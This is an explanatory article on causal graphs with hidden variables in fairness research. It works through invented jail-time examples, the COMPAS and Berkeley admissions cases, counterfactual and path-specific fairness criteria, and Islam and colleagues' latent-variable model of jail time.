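# Causal graphs of fairness with hidden causes, and why changing one cause can widen a gap in the outcome

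## What is a causal graph with hidden causes?

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. Statisticians also call it a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, because every arrow has a direction and no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. A hidden cause, or latent variable, is a variable in the graph that nobody has recorded, so researchers must infer its value from other variables. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew early causal graphs about a century ago, and epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists now use them to work out the effects of changing one part of a system. Fairness researchers use them to trace a gap between groups, such as a difference in pay or time spent in jail, back to the processes that produce it.

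Many causes in criminal justice go unrecorded. Courts record charges, convictions and sentences, but not how likely a person is to offend (as distinct from how often the police have arrested them) or how far unfair social processes have worked against them. *Fair Inference for Discrete Latent Variable Models* (Islam, Pan and Foulds, 2022) presents a statistical model of US jail time built around two such hidden causes, "risk of crime" and "systems of oppression" (systemic disadvantage).

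### A small graph of jail time

An invented example with five variables is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

| Variable | Recorded? | Arrows come into it from |
|---|---|---|
| Group membership | Yes | Nothing in the graph |
| Systemic disadvantage | No | Group membership |
| Risk of crime | No | Nothing in the graph |
| Criminal record | Yes | Systemic disadvantage, risk of crime |
| Jail time | Yes | Criminal record, systemic disadvantage, risk of crime |

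Each variable is a node. An arrow stands for a direct causal effect, and the node at its tail is a parent of the node at its head. A pathway is a chain of arrows from one variable to another. In this example, two pathways lead from group membership to jail time. One runs through systemic disadvantage alone, because a defendant who cannot afford bail or a good lawyer stays in jail longer. The other runs through systemic disadvantage and then the criminal record, because heavier policing of a neighbourhood leads to more convictions for the same conduct, and judges sentence people with convictions more harshly.

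A missing arrow is a stronger assumption than a drawn one. An arrow allows for an effect, which may be zero, while a missing arrow rules the effect out (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022, *Causal Fairness Analysis*). In the example, no arrow runs to risk of crime from either group membership or systemic disadvantage. This amounts to assuming that the two groups are equally prone to offend and that hardship never pushes anyone into crime. Many criminologists would dispute the second assumption, but the graph at least makes it easy to see. Data will often fail to settle the dispute, because several graphs usually fit the same observations (Traag and Waltman, 2022, *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*).

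Some statisticians object to drawing any arrow from race or gender because, they argue, nobody can assign a person a different one. Traag and Waltman keep such arrows and treat them as hypothetical questions (what if this person had belonged to the other group?), though they concede it is hard to say what else about the person would then have to change. They also warn against reading blame into the arrow. If a review panel treats applicants differently by gender, gender has an effect, but the panel is accountable for it.

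### Setting a variable and observing it

A graph lists causes without their strengths. Those come from structural equations, one for each node, which give the node's value as a function of its parents and of everything outside the model. For jail time T, in months, the equation might be

T = 2 + 4R + 2Z + 3U + e

where R is 1 for a person with a criminal record and 0 otherwise, Z is 1 for a high risk of crime, U is 1 for heavy systemic disadvantage, and e collects all other influences, which average out to zero. The equation works in one direction only. Giving someone a record adds four months to their jail time, but adding four months to their jail time does not give them a record.

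Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 30% of people in each have a high risk of crime. Heavy disadvantage affects 20% of group A and 60% of group B, independently of risk. The probability of having a record is 0.1 + 0.4Z + 0.3U.

People with a record spend an average of 8.9 months in jail and people without one spend 3.2, a difference of 5.7 months. In the equation, however, the effect of a record is only four months. The other 1.7 months arise because people with records are more likely to have a high risk of crime (55%, against 17% of people without a record) and to face heavy disadvantage (61%, against 29%). Both of these hidden variables also lengthen jail time directly. A variable that affects two others in this way is called a confounder. It makes them correlate even when neither affects the other, and it inflates or shrinks the correlation when one does.

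We can also set a record instead of observing it. To do this in the model, we delete the equation for R, give everybody the same fixed value, and leave the other equations alone. This removes the arrows into the criminal record from the graph. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator as notation for this. E[T | do(R = 1)] is average jail time if everyone had a record by intervention, whereas E[T | R = 1] is average jail time among those who have one. With the numbers above, do(R = 1) gives 7.8 months and do(R = 0) gives 3.8, so the true effect of a record is 4 months. An official who relied on the 5.7 months from court statistics would overestimate how much jail time per person a law sealing old records would save.

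If courts recorded risk and disadvantage, an analyst could compare people alike in both and recover the four months without any intervention. The analyst cannot make that comparison when these causes are hidden. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, draw a hidden variable with a dotted outline and show a graph in which one such variable affects both a cause and its effect. The size of that effect is then not identifiable, which means that the recorded data do not determine it, however much data there is.

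### Mediators and colliders

A mediator lies on a path between a cause and its effect. The criminal record mediates between systemic disadvantage and jail time. It is also a collider, a common effect of two variables, because risk of crime and systemic disadvantage both have arrows pointing to it. A variable can be both a mediator and a collider because each label describes its place on a particular path, and a variable can lie on several paths.

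The difference matters when an analyst holds a variable fixed, either by adding it to a regression or by studying only people who share one value of it. Holding a mediator fixed blocks the pathway through it, and holding a confounder fixed removes the misleading correlation it causes. Holding a collider fixed creates a new correlation. In the example, risk of crime and systemic disadvantage are independent in the population as a whole, but among people with a record, 68% of those without heavy disadvantage have a high risk of crime, against 46% of those with it. Heavy policing can also lead to a record, so a disadvantaged person with a record is less likely to have got it through a high risk of crime. Similarly, equal shares of groups A and B have a high risk in the whole population, but among people with records the shares are 60% in group A and 51% in group B.

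Traag and Waltman find this pattern in a well-known dispute over US police shootings. The economist Roland Fryer reported in 2019 that, among people the police had stopped, Black people were, if anything, less likely than white people to be shot. Being stopped is a collider if both a person's race and the threat they pose affect it. If officers stop Black people on weaker grounds, the Black people in the sample will be less threatening on average, so a lower rate of shootings per stop is compatible with racial bias in the decision to shoot. Including people who were not stopped would not fix the analysis, because a stop is also a mediator between race and being shot. Only a credible measure of threat would help, so the finding leaves open whether race affects the decision to shoot.

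### Two ways to measure a gap

A disparity, in the plain statistical sense, is a difference between groups in the average or the distribution of some variable. (Traag and Waltman use the word more narrowly, for a causal effect that includes at least one unjustified step.) Average jail time in the invented example comes out as follows:

- Group A: 2 + 4(0.28) + 2(0.3) + 3(0.2) = 4.32 months
- Group B: 2 + 4(0.40) + 2(0.3) + 3(0.6) = 6.00 months

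The figures 0.28 and 0.40 are the shares of each group with a record. The disparity is 1.68 months as a difference in means and 0.72 as a ratio of the smaller mean to the larger, where 1 would mean equality. Islam and colleagues report both types of measure for probabilities instead of means. They use "demographic parity" to mean the difference between groups in the probability of a result. The p%-rule is the ratio of those probabilities, and generalises a guideline in US employment law that one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's.

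The difference and the ratio can lead to different conclusions about whether things have improved. If everybody's jail time fell by one month, the difference would stay at 1.68 months, but the ratio would worsen from 0.72 to 0.66. If everybody's jail time fell by half, the difference would shrink to 0.84 months, but the ratio would stay at 0.72. So a claim that a policy narrowed "the disparity" is incomplete unless it specifies the variable and the measure.

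### The same gap from different causes

Neither number gives any hint of where the gap comes from. Of the 1.68 months, 1.20 run directly from systemic disadvantage to jail time and 0.48 run through the criminal record, a split known only because the example came with its equations. (Researchers call such portions path-specific effects.)

Plečko and Bareinboim make the point with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where the admission rate for men was 14 percentage points higher than for women. They write down two models that both yield this gap:

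- **gender → department → admission.** Men are 20 points more likely than women to apply to a science department, and science applicants are 70 points more likely to get in. The gap is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Gender has no direct effect on the decision.
- **gender → admission.** Being a man adds 14 points to the chance of admission. Men still favour the sciences, but the choice of department makes no difference.

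Ordering admissions staff to ignore gender would close the gap in the second model but would not change it in the first. Closing the gap in the first model would require changing which departments women apply to or how many places those departments offer.

As written, the first model admits 45% of women and the second only 10%, but raising the base rate in the second model makes the two agree on every admission rate by gender. After that, only the department column in the data can distinguish them. In the actual figures for 1973, four of the six largest departments admitted women at a higher rate than men, which is strong evidence against the second model. If nobody had recorded the departments, department would be a hidden cause, and no number of applications could tell the models apart. The same problem arises with jail time, because risk of crime and systemic disadvantage are hidden causes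 of it.

A policy based on a wrong guess about the mechanism can be harmful, not just ineffective. Traag and Waltman imagine a labour market in which women do more childcare than men and employers avoid hiring people who do a lot of it. Training recruiters out of gender bias would achieve nothing, because in this example they have none. A quota for women would equalise the hiring rates, but employers would hire more women without childcare duties and fewer men with such duties, which would reinforce the idea that a career and childcare are incompatible.

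A cause can affect the outcome even when there is no gap. Baer and colleagues give an example in which a cause acts through two pathways whose effects have opposite signs and cancel exactly, leaving no correlation between the cause and the outcome. They note that exact cancellation is rare. Partial cancellation doesn't require the two effects to be equal in size, and it is one reason why removing a single cause can widen a gap.

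### How COMPAS became the standard example

Much of the research in this area uses data from Broward County, Florida. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica reported in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that, among Broward County defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. Northpointe, the company that made the score, rejected the charge of racial bias in equivant's *Response to ProPublica* (COMPAS is now an equivant product). It argued that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. ProPublica's own figures are close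 on this measure, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score reoffended.

Both sides could be right. As Baer and colleagues recount, two papers in 2017 proved that a score cannot satisfy both standards of fairness at once when the groups reoffend at different rates and prediction is imperfect. The dispute drew many researchers into the field, and the Broward County records became one of its three most used datasets, according to the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). The survey also advises scepticism towards sweeping real-world claims based on those records.

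Both standards compare scores with outcomes without using a causal graph. Plečko and Bareinboim draw one for the same data, in which non-white defendants are nine percentage points more likely to get a high-risk label. That gap could reflect a direct effect of race, an indirect effect through juvenile and prior offences, or differences between the groups in age and gender. Their graph is also based on official records. In most of ProPublica's analysis, "reoffending" meant being arrested again within two years, so crimes the police never noticed did not count. The data do not include a defendant's actual risk of committing a crime.

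## Which pathways can a fairness intervention change?

The phrase "fairness intervention" can mean three things. An intervention on the world, such as a housing programme, changes a real cause. A constraint on a decision rule limits how a judge, an employer or an algorithm may use information. A constraint on inference requires a model's estimates of a hidden cause to look similar across groups, which does not by itself change what happens to anyone. The three act on different parts of a causal graph, although people describe them all as removing the effect of race or poverty.

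### Three interventions on one graph

In the invented jail-time example, systemic disadvantage directly causes 1.20 months of the 1.68-month gap in jail time and causes the other 0.48 months through the criminal record.

Suppose a housing and legal-aid programme cuts the share of group B facing heavy disadvantage from 60% to 40%. The share of group B who acquire a record then falls from 40% to 34%, the group's average jail time falls from 6.00 months to 5.16, and the gap between the groups halves to 0.84 months. Both pathways contribute less to the gap because both start from disadvantage.

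Now suppose legislators forbid judges to consider criminal records. This deletes the term 4R from the equation for jail time. Disadvantage and criminal records are as common as before, but records no longer lengthen anyone's sentence. The gap falls to 1.20 months, provided judges do not start to rely more on something else.

Finally, suppose an analyst estimates the hidden risk of crime from criminal records. In the example, 55% of people with a record and 17% of people without one are high-risk overall. Applying these rates to each group gives an estimated high-risk share of 28% in group A and 32% in group B, although the true share is 30% in both. Forcing the two estimates to be equal improves them, but only because the groups have the same risk. If the groups had different risks, the same constraint would introduce an error. Changing the estimates affects jail time only if someone uses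 them to make decisions.

| Intervention | What changes | What stays the same | Gap in average jail time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Everything | 1.68 months |
| On the world: less disadvantage in group B | Disadvantage, records, jail time | The equations | 0.84 months |
| On the decision rule: judges ignore records | The equation for jail time | Disadvantage, risk, records | 1.20 months |
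| On inference: equal estimates of risk | The estimates | Every person and every equation | 1.68 months |

Islam and colleagues' model of jail time constrains inference, whereas most formal fairness criteria constrain a decision rule and leave the rest of society unchanged. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) give the example of a bank that lends fairly to women and men. Businesses owned by women will still do worse if customers avoid them. Kusner and colleagues hope that fair lending would gradually weaken this prejudice by increasing the number of successful businesses owned by women, but they offer this as something to model, not as a finding.

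A constraint on a score may not carry over to the decisions based on it. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, imagine a company that used to hire 49% of female applicants and 51% of male ones. An accurate score gives every woman 0.49 and every man 0.51. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires every man and no women, so the gap grows from two percentage points to 100.

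### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues call a prediction counterfactually fair if a person would have received the same one had they belonged to a different group. Let G be group membership, X the person's other recorded characteristics, and Ŷ(g′) the prediction they would have received with membership g′. For every person with G = g and X = x, the criterion requires

P(Ŷ(g) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ(g′) = y | X = x, G = g)

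for every possible prediction y and every other group g′. Changing the person's group also changes whatever group membership causes, such as their schooling or test scores. Their hidden background causes stay the same. The calculation has three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the person's hidden causes from what the data record about them.
2. Change their group membership, leaving the hidden causes alone.
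3. Recompute everything downstream, including the prediction.

In a made-up example, a test score equals 150 + 6K − 4G, where K is hidden knowledge and G is 1 for members of a disadvantaged group. An applicant with G = 1 scores 152, so K must be 1. If G were 0 and K were still 1, the score would be 156. A college that admits everyone who scores above 155 violates the criterion, because it rejects this applicant but would have admitted the same person had they been in the other group. A college that admits people based on K satisfies it.

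The easiest way to meet the criterion is to use only variables that group membership does not affect. Recorded data often contain few such variables, so the method often relies on hidden causes.

Leaving group membership out of the data, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, does not guarantee counterfactual fairness and can remove it. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars more than other people, but they drive no more aggressively. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone will overcharge members of that group. If the insurer uses both colour and race, a linear regression corrects for the group's preference for red and leaves an estimate of aggressiveness, so the price is counterfactually fair even though race is one of the inputs.

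Counterfactual fairness also rules out some perfectly accurate predictions. If prejudiced employers reject members of one group, more of them will lose income and default on loans. A bank that correctly predicted every default would violate the criterion, because some of those borrowers would have repaid had they belonged to the other group.

Kusner and colleagues considered a weaker fairness rule, which requires only that changing everyone's group leave the average prediction unchanged. They rejected it because a predictor could satisfy it while discriminating strongly against half of the individuals and strongly in favour of the other half.

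### The law-school example

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict a student's average grade in the first year from their earlier grades (GPA) and their score on the entrance exam (LSAT). The authors believed that race and sex affect all three, so no recorded variable was safe to use. They therefore assumed a hidden cause, knowledge (K), which is independent of race (R) and sex (S):

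- GPA is normally distributed around b₁ + k₁K + r₁R + s₁S.
- LSAT follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is exp(b₂ + k₂K + r₂R + s₂S).
- The first-year average is normally distributed around k₃K + r₃R + s₃S.

They fitted these equations to the data, inferred a probability distribution for each student's K, and trained a predictor on K alone. Inferring K requires the student's race and sex, as the insurer's calculation does. A second version, without K, predicted GPA and LSAT from race and sex and used only the residuals, the amounts by which each student did better or worse than predicted.

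| Predictor | Information used | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair, residuals | GPA and LSAT residuals | 0.918 |
| Fair, hidden knowledge | Inferred K | 0.929 |

Counterfactual fairness raised the error by 5% to 6% relative to the full model. In simulations of the scores each student would have had with a different race or sex, the full model's predictions shifted whenever race changed, and the unaware model's shifted too, though less. Changing sex made little difference, because sex had only a weak effect on GPA and LSAT scores.

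The simulation assumes that Kusner and colleagues' graph is correct, so it cannot show that the graph is right. The assumption that knowledge is independent of race matters most. If poor schools leave some students knowing less, the model attributes the shortfall to race's direct effect on scores, and K measures how much a student knows compared with others of the same race and sex. Some admissions officers would want that measure, but others would want to know whether the student is ready for the course. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable could not identify the right one. Inferring K from a few grades requires further assumptions.

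Kusner and colleagues also conclude that a method Christos Louizos and colleagues proposed in 2015 is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness. The method penalizes a model for giving different estimates of a hidden cause to people who have the same recorded characteristics but belong to different groups. In the made-up test above, a score of 152 implies K = 1 for a member of the disadvantaged group and K = 1/3 for anyone else. Forcing the two estimates to match would erase the allowance for disadvantage.

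### Path-specific effects

Counterfactual fairness blocks every pathway from group membership to the decision, but many people find some of those pathways acceptable. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) start from the question a US appeals court posed for employment discrimination cases: would the employer have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and everything else the same? Keeping everything else the same means leaving the mediators unchanged.

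Write Y(1, M(0)) for the outcome a person would have if their group were 1 but their mediators, such as qualifications, had the values they would take in group 0. The average effect of group membership then splits in two:

- Direct effect: E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)]
- Indirect effect: E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

The two add up to the total effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

A path-specific effect applies the same idea to any chosen pathway. Group membership takes its new value along that pathway and its old value everywhere else. For the criminal-record pathway in the jail-time example, the share of people with a record takes group B's value (0.40) and everything else stays at group A's values. Average jail time is then 2 + 4(0.40) + 2(0.3) + 3(0.2) = 4.80 months, which is 0.48 months more than group A's 4.32.

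Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as the presence of certain path-specific effects. In their example of a construction firm, gender may affect hiring directly, through the number of children an applicant has, or through a test of strength. They consider the test a legitimate pathway and the other two illegitimate. To remove an illegitimate effect, they fit a model as closely as possible to the data while keeping that effect within chosen limits. They call the result a "fair world". Because real applicants come from the unfair world, the method averages over the values the affected mediators might take in the fair world instead of using an applicant's own values.

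Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object that averaging throws away useful information about the individual. They would correct the person's record instead. Suppose that group membership adds p to the outcome directly and q to a mediator M, and that both of these links are unfair. M in turn adds r per unit to the outcome and s per unit to another mediator, L, which adds t per unit to the outcome. In a linear model the unfair effect is

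p + q(r + st)

Subtracting the unfair part from the prediction for a member of the affected group keeps the other information in that person's M and L. If group membership also affects L in a way people consider fair, that effect remains. An error in the graph or its equations will make the correction wrong.

Nabi and Shpitser also tested their approach on the Broward County records, using it to predict reoffending. They assumed, for illustration, that the pathway from race through prior convictions is fair and that only the direct effect is not. In their unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. Limiting that multiplier to between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%. Dropping race from the model lowered accuracy to 64.0%. They also built an approximation of COMPAS, whose formula is secret, and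 estimated a direct effect of 2.1 on the same scale.

### Direct, indirect and spurious parts of a gap

An observed gap can also contain a part that group membership does not cause. If older people are more common in one group and age affects the outcome, the groups will differ even if group membership has no effect. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, call this the spurious part, and give a formula that splits an observed gap into all three. With W for the mediators, and leaving out the reversed signs that some papers use, the split is:

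- Gap: E[Y | G = 1] − E[Y | G = 0]
- Direct: E[Y(1, W(0)) | G = 0] − E[Y(0) | G = 0]
- Indirect: E[Y(1) | G = 0] − E[Y(1, W(0)) | G = 0]
- Spurious: E[Y(1) | G = 1] − E[Y(1) | G = 0]

The direct part is the change in group 0's average outcome if the decision-maker treated its members as group 1 but their mediators stayed as they are. The indirect part is the further change if their mediators also became what they would be under membership 1. The spurious part is the difference that would remain between the two groups if everyone had membership 1. The three parts add up exactly to the gap.

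In the invented jail-time graph, the spurious part is zero because group membership and jail time share no causes. The direct part is also zero because every pathway from group membership runs through disadvantage, so the whole 1.68 months is indirect. An analyst who treated disadvantage as the starting point would call 1.20 of those months direct, because "direct" means only that no variable in the graph lies between the starting point and jail time.

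If the data record every confounder and mediator, an analyst can estimate the parts of the gap without knowing the structural equations. To estimate the direct effect, the analyst compares members of the two groups who have the same confounders and mediators, and averages the differences in outcome. The result still depends on which variables the analyst treats as confounders and which as mediators. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) analysed the gap between men and women in the chance of a low income, using US census records (the Adult dataset). One analysis treated education as a confounder and working hours as a mediator, and the direct effect of gender was about 16 of the 19 percentage points. Another treated family relationship and native country as confounders, and working hours and occupation as mediators. In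 that analysis, 97% of a 17-point gap was spurious, and the total effect of gender was half a percentage point.

These results support nearly opposite conclusions about discrimination. The second looks fragile because the relationship column includes the categories "husband" and "wife", which almost reveal a person's gender. It also assumes that gender does not influence a person's family situation. Using the same dataset, Nabi and Shpitser treated marital status as a mediator and removed the pathway through it as unfair.

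### Who decides which pathways are fair?

Whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator is a factual question, even if the data cannot answer it, but whether a pathway is fair is a moral question. At Berkeley, women more often applied to departments with higher rejection rates. Chiappa and Gillam wrote in 2018 that this effect of gender was not unfair. Chiappa and Isaac argued in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) that it could be fair or unfair. Rejecting more women because of the departments they chose may be fair if the question is what the college is responsible for. The same pathway may be unfair if society discouraged women from applying to other departments. It would also be unfair if the college had cut places in the departments that women preferred. The arrows from gender to department and from department to admission are the same in each case.

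Chiappa and Isaac also disagree, in effect, with Nabi and Shpitser's assumption about prior convictions. Police patrol some neighbourhoods far more than others, so race can affect how many prior arrests people have even if they behave the same way. If that pathway is unfair too, a model that removes only the direct effect of race leaves some unfairness in place.

The law makes some of these choices. Plečko and Bareinboim connect direct effects with the US doctrine of disparate treatment, which forbids using a protected characteristic in a decision. They connect indirect and spurious effects with disparate impact, which covers neutral-looking practices that harm one group, though a "business necessity" defence can justify some of them. Technical work usually takes the set of unfair pathways as given. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) and *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal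 Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) offer ways to fit a model once someone has chosen the unfair pathways, and leave that choice to ethics and context.

Some philosophers doubt that we should judge fairness by sorting causal pathways into acceptable and objectionable ones. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, consider a court that counts low income as evidence of guilt. If members of one racial group earn less because they have chosen to live modestly, the pathway from race to income is not objectionable, but it still seems unfair to convict them partly because they earn less.

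Counterfactual fairness has the opposite problem. Suppose discrimination has pushed more people of one race into poverty and some of them into crime, and a court convicts people on the strength of bullet casings left at the scene. Race then affects convictions, so the court violates the criterion, even though its evidence reflects who committed the crime. Di Bello and colleagues propose that an innocent person should face the same risk of conviction whatever their group:

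P(C = 1 | do(G = 1), do(Y = 0)) = P(C = 1 | do(G = 0), do(Y = 0))

Here C = 1 means conviction and Y = 0 means innocence. Fixing innocence removes any effect that runs through actual guilt. The principle would sometimes require a court to take race into account, for instance by giving less weight to eyewitnesses if segregation means that innocent Black people are more often near crime scenes. It also rests on the moral judgment that a court need not answer for the social causes of crime. The principle would be hard to check in practice because guilt is a hidden variable.

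### Can everyone prefer a less constrained policy?

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) raises the most general objection to these criteria. It considers a college with a limited number of places. The college's decision-makers all want students who will graduate, and none objects to admitting more students from an under-represented group. They differ only in how much weight they give to diversity. The paper proves that, for almost every possible population of applicants, a policy that satisfies any of several causal criteria is "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that every one of those decision-makers would strictly prefer some other policy that needs no more places.

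The theorem covers path-specific fairness, of which counterfactual fairness is a special case. It also covers counterfactual equalized odds and conditional principal fairness. Counterfactual equalized odds requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and equal rates among those who would not. Conditional principal fairness requires equal rates across groups among applicants who share some chosen characteristics and would have the same outcomes as each other, both if admitted and if rejected.

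The main conditions are these:

- Decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group.
- The value they place on applicants varies continuously, without large clumps of people who have exactly the same value.
- Every group contains some applicants worth admitting.
- For path-specific and conditional principal fairness, the characteristics that define similar applicants take a finite number of values, and there are enough people from each group at those values.

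"Almost every" is a technical term meaning that exceptions exist but are as rare as picking one exact number at random from a continuous range.

Equalized odds shows why the result holds. The best policies set a cut-off for each group and admit everyone above it. With two groups, the number of places and the requirement of equal admission rates among future graduates determine both cut-offs, so the admission rates among people who would not graduate will match only by coincidence.

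A simulation of 100,000 applicants illustrates the theorem. In it, race affects applicants' educational opportunities and, through them, their preparation and test scores. For each fairness criterion tested, some other policy produced both more graduates and more students from the under-represented group. Counterfactual fairness did especially badly, because the only policies that satisfied it gave every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their score.

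A second theorem explains the lottery. Suppose the highest chance of admission for any applicant is 80%. Counterfactual fairness requires that applicant's chance to equal the average chance of all the people the applicant might have been in the other group. Since no one has a chance above 80%, the average can reach 80% only if all of those people have an 80% chance. If the applicant might have had any score in the other group, everyone in that group must have an 80% chance. The same reasoning in reverse shows that everyone in the applicant's own group must also have an 80% chance. Adding a characteristic that race does not affect, such as age, would let the college select by age but still not by test score.

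This argument fails if changing an applicant's race would shift their score by a fixed amount, because the college could then use cut-offs that differ by that amount. The residual version of the law-school model makes this assumption. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such fixed shifts are rare in practice, since race probably affects different people's scores in different ways. The lottery result also does not apply to versions of path-specific fairness that compare averages over broader categories of applicants, although the first theorem usually does. The general theorem does not cover counterfactual predictive parity, which requires only that, among rejected applicants, equal shares of each group would have graduated. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that this criterion still leads to dominated policies in some common cases, including their college example.

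Supporters of causal criteria can accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion. Nabi and Shpitser had already argued that a fair method must ignore some useful information, because using all of it optimally makes a decision discriminatory. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) measures the loss for each pathway. It divides the reduction in disparity from constraining the pathway by the resulting increase in prediction error. A policymaker could use this ratio to see which pathways can be blocked with little added error relative to the reduction in disparity.

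The theorem also covers only certain preferences. It excludes those of a decision-maker who cares whether the college would have treated an applicant the same in another group, independently of how many people graduate and who they are. It also excludes the preferences of applicants, some of whom would lose their places under the preferred policy. But the objection is strong for people who care about graduation and diversity, because the constraints can reduce both. Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend that such people state how much they value diversity and choose the policy with the best expected results. That still requires causal knowledge, since the college must estimate who would graduate if admitted.

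The interventions discussed so far constrain a decision rule and leave the applicants unchanged. In the simulated college, the gap in test scores begins with unequal educational opportunities. Better schools for the disadvantaged group would raise preparation and scores before anyone applied, and could give the college more graduates and a more diverse class than any admissions rule could achieve with the original applicants.

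## What did the COMPAS jail-time model do, and what did it find?

Islam and colleagues built their jail-time model to illustrate a general method for keeping estimates of a hidden cause similar across groups. They imagined it being used in courts that already use COMPAS, where a judge would see the model's "fair" risk score next to the COMPAS score. In the 2022 preprint, they hoped a rival score would encourage judges to think critically about COMPAS. In the 2024 published version, they described the model as an illustration and wanted criminologists to help with its design before anyone considers using it in court.

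The paper uses a driving example to explain why an analyst might want to alter a model's inferences. Police stop drivers from racial minorities more often than white drivers, so a model trained on traffic data may infer that minority drivers are more aggressive. The data may support that inference, but the analyst may know from other evidence that it is wrong, or may want to prevent it because of the harm it would do.

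### The graph

Risk of crime, which the paper labels z, can be low, medium or high. Systemic disadvantage, labelled u, has two levels.

| Variable | Recorded? | Arrows come into it from |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile misdemeanours, juvenile felonies, prior crimes, COMPAS score | Yes | Nothing in the graph |
| Systemic disadvantage (u) | No | Nothing in the graph |
| Risk of crime (z) | No | Juvenile record, prior crimes, COMPAS score |
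| Age | Yes | Systemic disadvantage |
| Charge degree | Yes | Systemic disadvantage |
| Jail time (t) | Yes | Risk of crime, systemic disadvantage, charge degree |

Race and gender do not appear in the graph. The analyst uses them only to measure gaps between groups or to penalise the model for those gaps. The graph also has no arrow from systemic disadvantage to the criminal record, so the model cannot represent heavier policing as a cause of part of a person's record.

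Some of the arrows make little sense as causes. A COMPAS score is a prediction, and raising someone's score does not make them more likely to offend. Disadvantage does not change anyone's age, though it may affect the age at which people end up in court. Islam and colleagues write that "the causal mechanisms are not explicitly modeled". Their arrows describe how the model calculates probabilities, and may not match what would happen if a real programme reduced disadvantage.

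The graph has no arrow from the COMPAS score to jail time, which could directly affect the results. According to ProPublica, Broward County uses COMPAS mainly to decide whether to release or detain defendants before trial, so a high score might lengthen a defendant's stay in jail even if the defendant is unlikely to offend. The model would treat any such effect as an effect of risk of crime.

It is also unclear what "jail time" measures. The dataset records when people entered and left jail, and mlr-org, which maintains a copy for users of its machine-learning software, calculates length of stay by subtracting one date from the other. Islam and colleagues do not explain how they calculated theirs. Their model produces averages of between one and three weeks, which looks more like time awaiting trial than a typical sentence. The data cannot confirm this, because *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*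 notes that they do not clearly indicate who was held in custody before trial.

### The equation for jail time

The model predicts jail time with a linear regression:

t = β₀ + β_z + β_u + β_c + e

Here β₀ is a baseline, β_z depends on the person's level of risk, β_u on their level of disadvantage and β_c on the degree of the charge. The error e follows a normal distribution. Because the terms are added together, heavy disadvantage changes jail time by the same amount for a low-risk person as for a high-risk one, so the equation cannot represent a judge who is harsh on disadvantaged defendants only when they also seem dangerous.

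Nothing in the data marks one level of z as "high risk". The model would fit equally well if two levels swapped names along with all their parameters. Islam and colleagues deal with this by choosing prior distributions, which encode beliefs about the coefficients before any data are used. In their income example, a prior can make the level named "hard-working" more likely to go with high earnings. Such a prior settles which level gets which name, but it cannot show that z measures risk of crime instead of something else that keeps people in jail.

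### Inferring the hidden causes

Each person has one of six combinations of hidden causes (three levels of risk times two of disadvantage). The task is to estimate how probable each combination is, given the person's recorded data. In many models the exact calculation is impractical, so Islam and colleagues use a general technique called variational inference, which turns the task into an optimisation problem:

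1. A neural network takes a person's juvenile record, prior crimes, COMPAS score and jail time, and outputs probabilities for low, medium and high risk. Another network takes age, charge degree and jail time, and outputs probabilities for the two levels of disadvantage.
2. The computer calculates how well these probabilities and the current regression coefficients account for the recorded data.
3. It adjusts the networks and the coefficients slightly to improve the result, then repeats the process with another batch of people.

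The quantity it tries to increase is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Leaving out the priors on the coefficients, it is

ELBO = E_q[log p(x, z, u)] − E_q[log q(z, u | x)]

where x is everything recorded about a person, p is the probability under the model, and q is the networks' estimate. The first term is high when the hidden causes that the networks consider likely also fit the data well. The second discourages the networks from being more certain than the data justify. The ELBO can never exceed the log-probability of the data, and the shortfall measures how far q is from the exact answer.

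The adjustments in step 3 require quantities that change smoothly, but a switch from "medium" to "high" is a jump. The Gumbel-softmax trick replaces the choice of one level with a blend of all three. A temperature setting controls how close the blend is to a single choice. For example, ignoring the random noise the method adds, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% stay the same at a temperature of 1 and become 94%, 6% and 0.1% at 0.25. Training starts with a high temperature and lowers it.

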